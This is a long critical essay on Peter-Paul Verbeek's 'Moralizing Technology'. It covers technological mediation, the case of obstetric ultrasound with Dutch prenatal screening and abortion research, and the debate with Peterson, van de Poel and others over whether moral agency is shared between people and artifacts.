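# Peter-Paul Verbeek's "Moralizing Technology" (2011) and the dispute over the morality of things

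## What the book argues and where its ideas come from

*Moralizing Technology: Understanding and Designing the Morality of Things* (2011) is a 200-page book by the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, published by the University of Chicago Press. Verbeek argues that technologies help to shape both the decisions people make and the situations in which they have to make them. He concludes that morality belongs to people and things in combination. This contradicts the common, usually unstated view that human beings are moral agents and the things they make are neutral tools. The New Books Network's summary of the book points to the National Rifle Association's slogan "Guns don't kill people; people do" as a blunt version of that view.

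Verbeek, born in 1970, was professor of philosophy of technology at the University of Twente when the book came out, and also held a part-time chair at Delft University of Technology. He was already known for *What Things Do*, published in Dutch in 2000 and in English in 2005, and the new book builds directly on it. The earlier work describes how artifacts shape perception and action but does not quite develop an ethics. Near its end, Verbeek writes that design is "unavoidably a moral activity". Albert Borgmann, a philosopher of technology whose own theory the book discusses, quoted that line in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and remarked that the philosophical work on moral norms still had to be done. Van der Burg (2012) draws the same contrast in *Material morality*, describing the first book as analytical and descriptive and the second as a call for a normative ethics.

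The book's title draws on a proposal by Hans Achterhuis, Verbeek's former teacher. People often moralize one another, for example by telling each other to take shorter showers or to buy a ticket before boarding. Achterhuis wanted them to moralize their material surroundings too, so that a water-saving showerhead would reduce water use and a turnstile would ensure that passengers had tickets. Dutch critics saw this as a threat to freedom and democracy. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) defended a version of the proposal, arguing that technologies influence what people do in any case, so designers should attend to that influence.

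### Mediation of perception and of action

Verbeek calls that influence technological mediation. When someone uses a technology, it shapes how that person perceives the world and acts in it. The idea goes back to Martin Heidegger's description of tools in *Being and Time* (1927). Someone driving a nail into a wall attends to the nail and hardly notices the hammer unless it breaks. Verbeek infers that a tool in use connects a person to the world, and that the kind of tool affects the connection. He finds Heidegger's later work much less useful. It treats modern technology as a whole as a way of seeing everything as raw material. In that account, people first see the Rhine as a resource and then build a power plant in it. Verbeek thinks this reverses the order and overlooks the plant itself.

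Verbeek relies on Don Ihde for his account of perception. Ihde is the American philosopher who founded postphenomenology, the study of how particular technologies shape relations between people and their world. He distinguishes several such relations. For example, a person looks through glasses without noticing them, but has to read a thermometer and interpret the number. In both cases the instrument strengthens some features of the world and weakens others. An infrared image of a tree loses most of what the naked eye sees, but it shows whether the tree is healthy. People then act on what they see through such instruments, which is why Verbeek is interested in medical imaging, especially ultrasound scans during pregnancy, the book's main case.

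Verbeek bases his account of action on the concept of a script, which he takes from Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, French scholars of science and technology. A script is the action an artifact prescribes, much as a film script prescribes what the actors do. The standard example is the speed bump. A local authority that wants slower traffic can put up a sign, post a police officer beside the road, or install a speed bump. Latour calls the last of these delegation, because the authority hands the officer's task to the bump. *Artifacts and Attachment* (Verbeek, 2005) explains that the bump also changes the driver's aim. Someone who might have slowed down out of responsibility now slows down to save the shock absorbers. Latour calls such a change translation, and it can produce results nobody intended. A person who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating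 instant meals alone.

The bump also differs from the sign in that drivers don't have to understand it. It affects them through its shape and hardness, which is why Verbeek insists that things influence people as material objects and not only as carriers of meaning.

Verbeek finds the concept of a script useful but too narrow, because it covers action and leaves out perception. It also suggests that an artifact's influence is a property its designer built into it. His counterexample is the revolving door, which was designed to keep out draughts while letting people in. It also keeps out people in wheelchairs, though nobody intended that. Whether the door makes the building comfortable or inaccessible depends on the relation between the door and the person who comes up to it. Ihde uses the term multistability to mean that one technology can have different uses and meanings in different settings.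 The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. It changed where people could live and still keep up with their friends, but only because they took it up as a means of communication.

### The couch with a hidden pattern

Verbeek uses the same couch in both books to show how designers might apply these ideas. Sigrid Smits designed its upholstery for Eternally Yours, a Dutch collective of industrial designers who held that the worst environmental fault of consumer goods is that people discard them long before they wear out. The collective distinguished a product's technical, economic and psychological life spans, and thought the psychological one, which ends when the owner tires of the product, mattered most. The couch's velour has a stitched pattern that is invisible at first and gradually appears with use, so the couch acquires a new look at the age when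 others begin to look shabby.

Verbeek reasons that owners who care only about what a couch does could replace it with any equally comfortable one, and those who care only about its style could replace it with another in the same style. Attachment to a particular couch therefore has to depend on its material, and wear makes that attachment possible.

In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, the introduction to a 2012 symposium on *Moralizing Technology*, Selinger paraphrases the script as a request to bond with the couch and keep it, since it ages gracefully. Selinger adds that neither Verbeek nor Latour thinks furniture speaks. The script works through perception. The owner sees the emerging pattern and finds continuing to use the couch more attractive than throwing it out, about as directly as one sees that a smile is happy.

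That response depends on what the owner already values. Verbeek's example is a plastic coffee cup. Where people think plastic is worthless, the cup's script is to throw it away after use, but where they prize the material, the script might be to save it. By the same reasoning, the couch should fail in a household that wants its furniture to look new, because the owners would see the pattern as wear. The same stitching would therefore have the script in one home but not in the other. The couch illustrates the concept well but hardly tests it. Verbeek describes what the designers intended and says that owners are likely to grow attached, but *Materializing Morality* gives no figures for how long anyone kept the couch.

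### From mutual influence to mutual constitution

A defender of neutral tools could accept most of the theory so far, but Verbeek goes further. Phenomenology, the tradition of Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, studies the world as people experience it, and its classical authors hoped to reach a reality more basic than the one science describes. Verbeek gives up that hope but keeps their analysis of how people and the world are related. He argues that subject and object "constitute each other" in this relation, meaning that what a person is and what the world is for that person are both formed as the two interact, and that technologies help shape this interaction.

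Borgmann objected to this thesis when it first appeared in *What Things Do*. If one can sort the result into what the person contributes and what the world contributes, the thesis is ordinary realism plus the truism that people and their surroundings affect each other. If one cannot, nothing is left that deserves to be called constitution. Verbeek does say that neither side is absolute, since people cannot disclose any world they like and the world does not wholly determine them, but this seems to me to avoid the second difficulty only by accepting the first.

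His examples also support this. One can distinguish what the infrared camera adds from what the person reading the picture adds, and the door and the wheelchair user both exist before they meet. This isn't a problem for mediation theory, which requires only that technologies influence people. It matters more for the ethics, because Verbeek wants to conclude that moral agency does not reside in humans alone.

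### The case against humanist ethics

In *Cultivating humanity*, Verbeek argues that since the Enlightenment, ethics has centred on the individual as the source of moral decisions instead of on the good life. In *Moralizing Technology*, he traces this change to modern metaphysics, which divides reality into subjects, who think and intend, and objects, which are inert. Philosophers who accept this division have to place morality on one side of it, and almost automatically they choose the subject, who then asks how to act in a world of objects.

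Van der Burg shows how the two leading modern theories fit this picture. Kantian ethics treats the subject's autonomous choice as the source of moral agency. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism bases moral judgments on pleasure and pain, and so on experience of the objective world. But a human being still makes the judgments, and technologies count as instruments or as causes of benefit and risk.

Both theories can take artifacts into account. A utilitarian can count the injuries that a speed bump prevents, and a Kantian can ask whether the council that laid it showed drivers proper respect. Verbeek's complaint must therefore concern an earlier stage, where it has more force. Artifacts affect what people perceive and which options they have, and therefore what there is to decide. A theory that begins with a person already facing a choice leaves this out. Verbeek still thinks the old theories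 can be repaired. Martin Peterson, one of his sharpest critics, notes in the symposium that Verbeek allows for versions of both that would prescribe what combinations of people and technologies should do.

Verbeek calls his alternative a nonhumanist ethics, though reviewers often call it "posthumanist". The label can mislead, because he keeps humane values and rejects only the metaphysics that separates human subjects from everything else. He takes from Heidegger the idea that practical dealings with things come before any such separation, since a carpenter at work does not confront the hammer as an object. He takes from Latour the idea that people and things in a network produce action jointly. He also draws on Peter Sloterdijk, the German philosopher who wrote *Rules for the Human Zoo*. Sloterdijk argues that humanism, by defining human beings as animals with reason and speech, neglects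 their bodies, which genetic and reproductive techniques are opening to human choice.

Verbeek agrees with Latour only up to a point. Latour's principle of symmetry requires researchers to describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms, with no prior distinction between them. In 2005 Verbeek still claimed to share the intention behind this principle, but insisted that people and things remain distinct even though they are intertwined. In his reply to the symposium, he says more bluntly that he is not after symmetry. A mirror image is symmetrical with its original and takes its features from it, whereas people and things interact and contribute differently.

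Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, doubt that Verbeek can distinguish the human contribution from the artifact's. They argue that if people and artifacts constitute each other as parts of inseparable hybrids, his theory gives no way to tell the two contributions apart. This is a strong objection to mutual constitution. It is weaker against his account of mediation, which depends throughout on differences between people and things. For example, drivers, unlike speed bumps, have reasons for what they do.

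### The order of the book and the positions in dispute

The eight chapters move from theory to design. "Mediated Morality" introduces the subject, and "A Nonhumanist Ethics of Technology" argues against humanism. Chapter 3, "Do Artifacts Have Morality?", argues that moral agency belongs to combinations of people and technologies, and chapter 4, "Technology and the Moral Subject", draws on Michel Foucault for an account of freedom under technological influence. "Morality in Design" then discusses what designers should do, and "Moral Environments: An Application" covers ambient intelligence (surroundings that respond to the people in them) and persuasive technology (devices meant to change behaviour). Chapter 7, "Morality beyond Mediation", covers relations with technology beyond ordinary use, as when a device merges with the body. A FutureLearn course on the philosophy of technology calls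 this merging "fusion" and also describes "immersion", in which an active technological background interacts with people. The last chapter, "Conclusion: Accompanying Technology", proposes that philosophers work with engineers, designers and the public while a technology is still being developed.

Verbeek argues that moral agency is distributed between people and technologies and belongs to neither alone. The opposite view is that artifacts are neutral and that moral responsibility lies entirely with their makers and users.

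Many of Verbeek's critics take a middle position, accepting that artifacts matter morally but denying that this makes them agents or parts of agents. Ibo van de Poel, an ethicist of technology at Delft, agrees in the symposium that mediation deserves more attention but doubts that it calls for a new concept of moral agency. Arzroomchilar and Novotný hold that artifacts are still tools, though much more powerful ones than people used to think.

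Apart from the question of agency, Van der Burg objects that Verbeek wants to improve the technologies that are coming and seems to presuppose that they will come. He offers little basis for keeping technology out of some part of life, such as reproduction, or for limiting its effects there. Other critics question how he deals with power and with who gets to shape technology. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* raises a related question about postphenomenology in general, asking what research that starts from concrete relations between people and technologies can contribute to activist political critique.

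## How ultrasound scans change the decisions parents face

Verbeek recalls in *Moralizing Technology* that ultrasound "fundamentally shaped" the way he and his wife experienced their unborn child. He had already argued in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) that a scan may be physically non-invasive but is "far from non-invasive in a moral sense", because it affects what expectant parents see and what they then have to decide.

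When Verbeek wrote, Dutch clinics offered two routine scans. The first, between 10 and 12 weeks, showed how far along the pregnancy was. The sonographer could also measure the thickness of the fetus's neck (the nuchal translucency), which doctors used, usually together with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. At the second scan, at 20 weeks, the sonographer checked the fetus's whole body for defects, from heart conditions to a cleft lip. Verbeek points out that this timing leaves parents time to decide whether to end the pregnancy, since Dutch law permits abortion, under conditions, until the 24th week.

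### From the picture to the decision

A scanner turns reflected sound into a picture that someone has to read, so Verbeek places it with the thermometer among Ihde's instruments of interpretation. The picture enlarges the fetus, which at 11 weeks can look as big as a newborn baby. It also leaves out the mother's body, so the fetus seems to float in space as if already born. Parents who learn the sex from the scan can start using a name, and many put the print in the baby album. Verbeek concludes that ultrasound "constitutes" the fetus as an individual person.

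Ultrasound also makes the fetus a possible patient. The scanner's software helps obstetricians measure its body and estimate its risk of particular diseases. Pregnancy then becomes a medical process that professionals monitor, and people come to regard congenital defects as preventable suffering.

Ultrasound also changes relations within the family. Once the scan shows the fetus separately from the mother, she begins to look like its environment, possibly a harmful one, which gives others a reason to watch her habits. Knowledge that she used to have through her own body passes to health professionals. The father becomes more involved, because he can see the child for himself and employers give him time off more readily for a scan than for a visit to the midwife.

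Finally, ultrasound gives both parents decisions to make. If the scan reveals a defect, they can continue the pregnancy or end it. Declining the scan is also a choice, and it stands out in a society that considers it irresponsible not to look. Verbeek gives the example of a couple who want to know only the due date but may still find themselves studying the practitioner's face for signs of what the neck measurement shows.

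Verbeek thinks ultrasound can push parents in either direction. A scan may encourage abortion by giving parents a way to prevent suffering, or discourage it by strengthening their bond with the fetus. This makes the theory hard to refute by counting abortions, since a rise, a fall or no change would all be compatible with it. The claim that seeing the picture changes what parents feel, and therefore what they choose, is separate from the claim that the availability of a test creates a decision, whatever parents feel when they look at the screen.

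The bioethicist Catherine Mills, in *Seeing, Feeling, Doing*, calls Verbeek's analysis "not altogether novel", because feminist scholars had often discussed how ultrasound contributes to the idea of the fetus as a person. Verbeek draws on several of them and adds the argument that ethical theory has to change as a result.

### The amniocentesis trade-off

The neck measurement gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. In 2008, parents who wanted certainty needed amniocentesis, in which a doctor uses a needle to sample the fluid around the fetus. Verbeek put the risk of miscarriage from the procedure at about 1 in 250, though that figure is not a guide to the risk today.

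Suppose 10,000 women have amniocentesis, each with a 1 in 500 risk of carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome and a 1 in 250 risk of miscarriage from the procedure. Doctors would find about 20 affected pregnancies, and the procedure would cause about 40 miscarriages, nearly all of them of unaffected fetuses. Verbeek infers that many parents implicitly care more about ruling out Down's syndrome than about the risk of losing a healthy child.

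The result depends heavily on the risk of Down's syndrome and the rate of miscarriage. With a 1 in 50 risk of Down's syndrome, the same 10,000 procedures would find 200 affected pregnancies and cause the same 40 miscarriages. If amniocentesis caused a miscarriage only once in 1,000 procedures, the women in the original example would lose 10 pregnancies instead of 40. A scan can also prevent amniocentesis, if the estimated risk is low enough to reassure the woman, but Verbeek discusses only scans that lead to it.

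The Dutch programme has since changed. It added the non-invasive prenatal test (NIPT) in April 2017 (Gijtenbeek and Haak, 2017). The test analyses fetal DNA in the mother's blood, so it carries no risk of miscarriage, but an abnormal result still needs confirmation by an invasive test. *Prenatale screening* (2026), from the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS), lists three current screenings for fetal abnormalities: the NIPT and scans at about 13 and 20 weeks. The 13-week scan is still part of a research study, and early in 2026 ministry officials recommended extending its licence to January 2028.

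Participation in the blood test rose from 51.2% in 2020 to 73.5% in 2024, a year with 171,349 pregnancies, according to IQ Health's *Monitor 2024* (2026). About 0.5% of results were abnormal, or roughly 630 women. If all of them had amniocentesis, even the old risk of 1 in 250 would mean only two or three miscarriages. The trade-off that Verbeek called tragic has therefore become much less common.

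The decision parents face does not depend on a picture. The blood test gives them no enlarged image of the fetus and no "baby's first picture", but they still have to decide whether to take it and what to do if the result is abnormal.

The scans still lead to further decisions for parents. Radboudumc, in *Monitor 2022* (2024), found that 85.6% of pregnant women had the 20-week scan in 2022 and that sonographers suspected an abnormality in 4.0% of scans. Gijtenbeek and Haak explain that clinics then offer amniocentesis because almost any structural defect can accompany a chromosomal one. A woman who never asked about chromosomes can therefore receive a chromosomal diagnosis. About 5% of scans also show "soft markers", small features that are common in healthy fetuses but indicate a slightly higher chance of a disorder. These cases support Verbeek's remark that an innocent-looking scan can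 begin a process that the parents did not choose.

### Whether seeing the picture changes the decision

The idea that seeing a fetus deters abortion is older than Verbeek's article. Mills traces its popularity to a 1983 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which two doctors described two women who felt bonded to the fetus after a scan. Neither woman was a typical patient considering an abortion. Doctors had discovered one woman's pregnancy while X-raying injuries from domestic violence, and the other was in a trial of treatment for a hormonal disorder.

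Much larger studies now exist. *Relationship Between Ultrasound Viewing and Proceeding to Abortion* (Gatter, Kimport and colleagues, 2014) analysed the records of 15,575 visits to Planned Parenthood clinics in Los Angeles in 2011. Every patient had a scan and could choose whether to look at it, and 42.5% did. Abortion followed in 98.4% of pregnancies when the woman looked and 99.0% when she did not. Viewing was associated with continuing the pregnancy only among the 7.4% of women who were less certain of their decision, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.21 and a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 8.73.

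The stage of pregnancy mattered much more. At 17 to 19 weeks, the odds of continuing were almost 20 times those before nine weeks. Gatter and colleagues suggest that the scan's dating of the pregnancy influences women more than the picture does. That would fit Verbeek's account of the fetus as something measured better than his account of it as a person. But women may also feel differently about a later abortion even if they learn nothing from a scan.

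Because the women chose whether to look, the study cannot show that looking changed anyone's mind. Some may have looked because they hoped it would change theirs. In the Swedish interviews reported in *Perspectives on Abortion Services, the Pre‐Abortion Visit, and Telemedicine Abortion*, some women avoided the screen because they expected looking would make the abortion harder.

A Wisconsin law offered a better test. From July 2013, it required abortion providers to place the ultrasound screen in the woman's line of sight and describe the image, though she could look away. In *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law* (2017), Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues compared 5,342 patient charts from one clinic, covering the year before the law and the year after. The share of women who continued their pregnancies rose from 8.7% to 11.2%. Adjusted for other differences,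 the odds of continuing were 1.23 times as high under the law, though the confidence interval (1.01 to 1.50) barely excludes no effect. A separate analysis of the trend over time found no significant effect, but the sample may have been too small to detect one. Having to pay the full cost of the abortion was far more strongly associated with continuing the pregnancy (odds ratio 4.98).

The team also interviewed 23 women at the clinic, of whom 19 had seen the image. Most said it made no difference to their decision. Two, both unsure beforehand, said it helped them decide to continue. An earlier set of 20 interviews by Kimport and colleagues, reported in *Women's perspectives on ultrasound viewing in the abortion care context* (2012), also gave some support to the view that looking can dissuade women from abortion. Mills adds that some women in those interviews felt better about the abortion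 after seeing the fetus.

So the picture can affect a decision, but this apparently happens seldom, and mostly when the woman is undecided. These studies are an incomplete test of Verbeek's claim, because nearly all the women had come for an abortion, whereas he is mainly concerned with couples who want a child and then learn that something may be wrong. Research on wanted pregnancies, which Mills also reviews, suggests that scans may strengthen the mother's attachment somewhat, but the studies' methods differ too much to support a firm general conclusion. Nor do they show what a mother who wanted the child would do after a bad diagnosis.

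### Terminations after the 20-week scan began

Verbeek's one specific empirical claim about Dutch screening is that the 20-week scan "appears to increase" abortions for less severe defects such as a cleft lip. His source is a report in the newspaper *Trouw* of 11 December 2006, whose headline is a call for research into whether scans lead to more terminations. The report appeared three weeks before the scan became a national programme on 1 January 2007.

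Later research gives the claim little support. Ensing, Kleinrouweler and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of the 20‐week anomaly scan on prenatal diagnosis and management*, studied cleft lips, with or without a cleft palate, in the region around Amsterdam's Academic Medical Centre from 2001 to 2010. The proportion detected before birth doubled from 43% before 2007 to 86% afterwards, but terminations did not increase significantly. The study included only 123 prenatal diagnoses, so it could have missed a small rise. Fleurke‐Rozema, van de Kamp and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence, diagnosis and outcome of cleft lip with or without cleft palate*, examined 330 cases from 2008 to 2012. Detection before 24 weeks became more common, but the termination rate did not change significantly.

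In *Parental attitude toward the prenatal diagnosis of oral cleft* (2018), Maarse, Boonacker and colleagues surveyed parents at a Utrecht hospital who had learned before birth that their child had a cleft. Five of the 85 respondents had considered ending the pregnancy, but none did. About half called a cleft a cosmetic disability, and most of the others called it "just a little different". Parents who chose an abortion quickly may never have received a questionnaire, so the results don't rule out abortions after the diagnosis.

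Some evidence points towards Verbeek's claim. Smit, Bax and colleagues (2023), in *Decrease in Prevalence of Cleft lip, Alveolus and Palate*, used a national database of 7,412 patients from 1997 to 2019. After the 20-week scan became national, fewer children were born with a cleft lip, while more were born with a cleft palate alone, which sonographers do not usually detect at that stage. If scans led to terminations, one would expect a fall only in the clefts that sonographers can usually detect.

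Folic acid could produce the same pattern, though. Rozendaal, Luijsterburg and colleagues found in *Decreasing prevalence of oral cleft live births in the Netherlands, 1997-2006* that births with clefts were already falling before the national scan. They consider two explanations, more terminations after prenatal detection and wider use of folic acid, but both would mainly affect clefts involving the lip, so the birth figures cannot show which was responsible. The studies that counted terminations found no clear increase.

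The findings differ for more serious conditions. Gijtenbeek and Haak report that doctors diagnosed 43% of open spina bifida cases before 24 weeks in 2003–2006 and 88% in 2008–2011, while the share of cases that ended in termination rose from 37% to 69%. Deaths around birth fell from 30% to 7%, and the number of affected children alive at one month stayed the same. Many of the additional terminations probably involved fetuses that would have died anyway. The results for severe heart defects conflict. Terminations rose from 15.4% to 51.5% in a study of 269 patients but hardly changed, from 50.0% to 52.7%, in a group of 1,912.

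Gijtenbeek and Haak also argue that the scan has not led to more abortions overall, citing a national rate of 8.6 per 1,000 women in 2006 and 8.5 in 2014. This is weak evidence, because only 4.4% of the abortions in 2014 followed prenatal diagnosis, so even a large change in that group could have little effect on the total. The recent rise in Dutch abortions is hard to link to the scan for the same reason. Verloop (2025), in *Bestaansonzekerheid mag nooit een reden zijn om te besluiten tot abortus*, reports that an abortion doctor named the free 13-week scan as one possible cause, but adds that nobody has proved it.

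### Law, screening policy and social norms

These differences between conditions raise the question of how much the scanner itself contributes. In a country that banned abortion, the scanner would show the same picture and parents might bond with the fetus in the same way, but they would have no lawful choice about ending the pregnancy. The decision Dutch parents face depends on the 24-week limit, a health service that offers the scan to everyone, and doctors who can act on what they find.

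International comparison also suggests that the equipment alone doesn't explain what parents do. *Professional opinion on oral cleft during pregnancy* (2015) describes a "dramatic difference" between Israel and the Netherlands in the number of terminations for an isolated cleft. Yet 11.1% of prenatal care providers in Israel and 10.6% in the Netherlands thought such a cleft was a reason for termination, so the providers' attitudes don't explain the difference either. Counselling may still matter, since Maarse and colleagues found that health professionals considerably influenced what parents thought about clefts.

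Verbeek's suggestion that society expects parents to have the tests is harder to assess. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, cited TRIDENT-2, a large study of the NIPT in which 88% of participants in screening felt no social pressure to take part and 97% said they had chosen without pressure from their midwife or doctor. These figures leave out people who declined screening, and people who already agreed with a norm might not experience it as pressure. Declining is not rare, though, since more than a quarter of pregnant women did not take the NIPT in 2024.

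Verbeek can accept most of this. He says that the effects of ultrasound depend partly on how clinics organise the scan, and mediation theory is compatible with one technology working differently in different settings. But then the claim that ultrasound makes parents into decision-makers is really about ultrasound within a particular medical and legal system. This matters in practice because a government could change what parents have to decide by changing the law or how scans are offered, without changing the scanner.

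### How a belief arises and whether it is justified

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, object to what Verbeek infers from the case. They accept that technology may affect how people perceive a fetus and what they judge to be right. In their view, this concerns how someone came to hold a belief and leaves open both whether the belief is justified and what the fetus is. They observe that drinking a great deal changes how the world looks, but nobody draws conclusions about the world from that.

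Peterson and Spahn criticize Verbeek's statement that ultrasound gives the fetus "a new ontological status", which he uses to support the claim that humans and technologies no longer exist separately. They reply that many people's moral opinions also depend partly on what the Pope says, whether they follow him or react against him, but this does not mean that these people and the Pope do not exist separately.

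An essay in Public Discourse, an online journal, makes a related objection from an anti-abortion standpoint. It argues that the scan reveals a person who is already there and does not "constitute" one. It adds that the fetus can be a separate being and still be united with its mother. The essay assumes that the fetus is a person, and someone who denies this could use the same distinction between revealing and constituting a person to argue that the scan misleads parents. Verbeek's analysis cannot settle whether the fetus is a person, because it describes how the fetus appears to people looking at a screen.

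These objections succeed against the strong language of constitution. Peterson and Spahn also mention a weaker reading, on which technology influences which aspects of reality count as relevant, but they set it aside because it would not support Verbeek's larger conclusion. The weaker reading is nevertheless a more plausible account of what happens to parents. A couple who learn at 20 weeks that their child has a heart defect have something to consider that their grandparents could not have known, whatever the moral status of the fetus.

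Where a belief comes from can also affect how well justified it is, though more modestly. If parents feel that an 11-week fetus is already a baby partly because it fills the screen, learning that the image is magnified gives them a reason to distrust that part of the impression. Whether they should still regard the fetus as a person depends on other arguments.

The essay in Public Discourse accepts this practical side of Verbeek's case. It recommends that couples rule out abortion before they have a scan, which makes sense only if the scan might otherwise tempt them to consider it. It also credits Verbeek with showing that even a technology that seems harmless is not simply a neutral instrument. One can agree with this, and with his view that parents may deliberately decide how to deal with screening, without accepting that the scanner shares in their moral agency.

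## Whether moral agency is shared between people and things

A scanner could change what parents have to decide without taking any part in the decision. In the third chapter of *Moralizing Technology*, Verbeek argues that technologies do take part. He starts from two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral agency, intentions and freedom, and argues that people and technologies meet them only in combination:

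1. A moral agent must have intentionality in the ethical sense, the ability to form intentions, and must be free to act on them.
2. People form intentions in response to the world as they perceive it, and technologies help to shape what they perceive. Intentions therefore arise from people and technologies together.
3. Nobody is free from outside influences. Freedom is the ability to develop a relation to those influences, so it too belongs to people and technologies in combination.
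4. Moral agency is therefore distributed between people and technologies.

The second premise links two meanings of "intentionality": people's directedness toward the world, which is the phenomenological sense, and their having intentions to act. Someone who looks at a landscape through binoculars is directed toward it by way of the instrument, and Verbeek infers that this directedness belongs to the person and the binoculars together. Because people act on what they see, he extends the point to the intentions they form. He grants that artifacts have no minds, but he says that binoculars have the nonhuman part of a shared intentionality, because they direct people's attention and the Latin *intendere* means "to direct".

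Verbeek illustrates shared agency with Latour's example of a shooting, in which someone who wants revenge has a gun. Latour assigns the person a programme of action, revenge, and the gun another, shooting, and holds that killing results from the two together. In the manuscript that Selinger and the other symposium contributors read, Verbeek concludes that the agency lies in "the assembly of both", and adds that he is not denying human responsibility.

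In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Verbeek says that things do not have moral agency, and that "neither do humans". In his view, agency is the outcome of the interaction between them. This position is easily mistaken for the claim that things such as guns are moral agents. Verbeek recalls in *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014) that while he was working on the book, people asked him at least once a month whether he really wanted to blame cars for traffic accidents.

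An earlier version of the argument relied on the claim that people and technologies no longer exist separately, which Peterson and Spahn rejected. The 2011 version is better because it concerns only how people form intentions. But it still requires that whatever helps to form an intention has a share in it, and Verbeek does not defend this. A teacher may shape what a pupil wants to do in life, but when the pupil acts on that wish twenty years later, nobody thinks the pupil and the teacher together are the agent.

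### Mountains also shape experience

Peterson attacks this step in the symposium. He takes Verbeek's passage on binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners and replaces the technologies with "mountains". The Matterhorn gives climbers experiences they could not have anywhere else, and it even has a kind of direction, since the north face is the hardest to climb. If helping to shape experience is enough for a share in intentionality, then the Matterhorn has a share too. Peterson thinks this conclusion is absurd and the claim about thermometers is no better.

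Anthonie Meijers, a philosopher at Eindhoven, suggested to Peterson that the difference is that people make thermometers for a purpose, whereas nobody made the Matterhorn. Peterson accepted the difference but denied that Verbeek could use it, because Verbeek's criterion covers only how a thing shapes experience, not how it came to exist. Peterson also doubted that a thing's origin would make a moral difference, arguing that a maker's intention does not spread to the thing made.

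Verbeek took Peterson to be arguing that artifacts matter morally only because of the human intentions behind them. He replied that ultrasound changed abortion practices even though nobody developed it for that purpose. He added that refusing to recognize such unplanned effects makes it harder to redesign a technology to have better ones. He gave the same answer at greater length in 2014.

The answer doesn't address Peterson's own position, because he had raised the intentions behind artifacts only as a possible defence of Verbeek, and had rejected that defence. The appeal to unplanned effects even supports Peterson's case, since nobody planned the effects of the Matterhorn either. A scanner does differ from the Matterhorn in that its manufacturer can redesign it. But this affects what people can do about the scanner, and so what they are responsible for, without giving the scanner a larger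 share in the parents' decision.

Verbeek could instead accept that mountains share in agency, and Arzroomchilar and Novotný suspect that he might be comfortable with this. In their example, a man walking through a dense forest has to keep changing direction because of the trees, so the trees would be parts of a moral agent. Calling something part of an agent would then mean only that it made a difference. Their other example, in which Mary meets a man she hates and kills him with a sharp stone instead of a gun, is less damaging to Verbeek's view. The stone is a tool while she is throwing it, so he can treat it as he treats the gun and still leave out the trees.

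Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, discusses another way to exclude natural objects, proposed by Powers and Johnson. They call a speed bump an agent and a pothole merely a cause, though both slow cars down, because the bump's designers gave it a function. Verbeek can't easily adopt this distinction, since it rests entirely on the makers' intentions and he insists that an artifact's moral role goes beyond those. Brey thinks the proposal fails anyway. He argues that the car slowed down because designers and traffic controllers intended speed bumps to slow cars, and that this full explanation attributes no intentions to the bump.

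### One shooting, two agents

Peterson also asks who fires the gun. If Verbeek preserves human responsibility, the shooter must be an agent. If the shooter and the gun together are also an agent, one act has two agents, and Peterson sees no reason to exclude the gun itself as a third.

Organizations might seem to provide a precedent for shared agency, since a bank and its chairman can both be agents. Peterson replies that the two are responsible for different things. The chairman has to ensure that the bank adopts a policy against fraud, and the bank has to carry it out. He thinks nobody would accept that the bank and its board members both take every decision about bonuses. But his reply overlooks cases where the responsibility is for the same thing, since a company and the director who signed its false accounts can both be guilty of the same fraud. Still, a company differs from a shooter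 with a gun because it has its own procedures for making decisions, and other people in it could have stopped the director. The shooter and the gun together have no way of making decisions that the shooter doesn't have alone.

Verbeek answers that his position is much less complicated than Peterson makes it. He argues that once we stop assuming that only autonomous beings can be moral agents, a person can admit that a technology influenced an action and still take responsibility for it. This is a good reply to anyone who fears that the theory excuses the shooter, but it doesn't explain why a second agent is needed. A person who can take responsibility already seems to be a moral agent. Verbeek's 2014 wording has the same problem. He describes composite agency as the result of coupling the morality of things with "human moral agency", so humans must already have moral agency before the coupling.

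Verbeek thinks virtue ethics suits his theory particularly well because it asks how to live, and people always live among things. Peterson's remaining objection is that virtue ethics evaluates the life of the agent, so if the shooter and the gun together are the agent, they would have to lead a good or a bad life. Verbeek could sensibly reply that virtue ethics is about a human life that includes the use of tools, but then the life belongs to the person and not to the combination.

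### Wholes, parts and responsibility

Ibo van de Poel finds two different claims in the book. Verbeek often says that only combinations of people and technologies have agency, but when he discusses design he speaks of the designer, the user and the technology as each having agency. Van de Poel suspects that Verbeek infers the technology's agency from that of the combination. This would be a fallacy of division, like inferring that van de Poel's leg can think because van de Poel can.

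Verbeek replies that a thing can have a share in agency without being an agent. This is coherent, since a leg has a share in walking although it cannot go for a walk by itself. The reply answers the charge of fallacy, but a "share" in this sense is only a contribution. Arzroomchilar and Novotný say that the binoculars provide a framework for seeing, while only the person looks. Verbeek has not shown that this description leaves anything out.

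Van de Poel's worry about responsibility is more fundamental. People ordinarily connect moral agency with responsibility. Verbeek says that technologies cannot be responsible for anything, but that the combination of humans and technologies bears moral responsibility. If so, the combination and the human being in it are responsible, but the technology is not. Verbeek could separate agency from responsibility, but van de Poel points out that he would still have to explain why people can bear responsibility and artifacts cannot.

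In reply, Verbeek argues that technologies help determine what people can be responsible for, as ultrasound does for expectant parents. He adds that people who understand such effects can take responsibility for them when they design and use technology, so his theory makes people more responsible. These claims are plausible, but they concern human responsibility. They give designers more to consider but do not show that the combination of person and technology is responsible for anything.

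Christian Illies and Meijers make a similar objection in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), a volume that Peter Kroes edited with Verbeek. They point out that courts do not imprison a murderer together with his pistol. Verbeek calls this objection remarkable, since a pistol can help shape an action without being something anyone could blame. He is right about the pistol, but Illies and Meijers were asking about the combination of man and pistol, which was supposed to be the agent.

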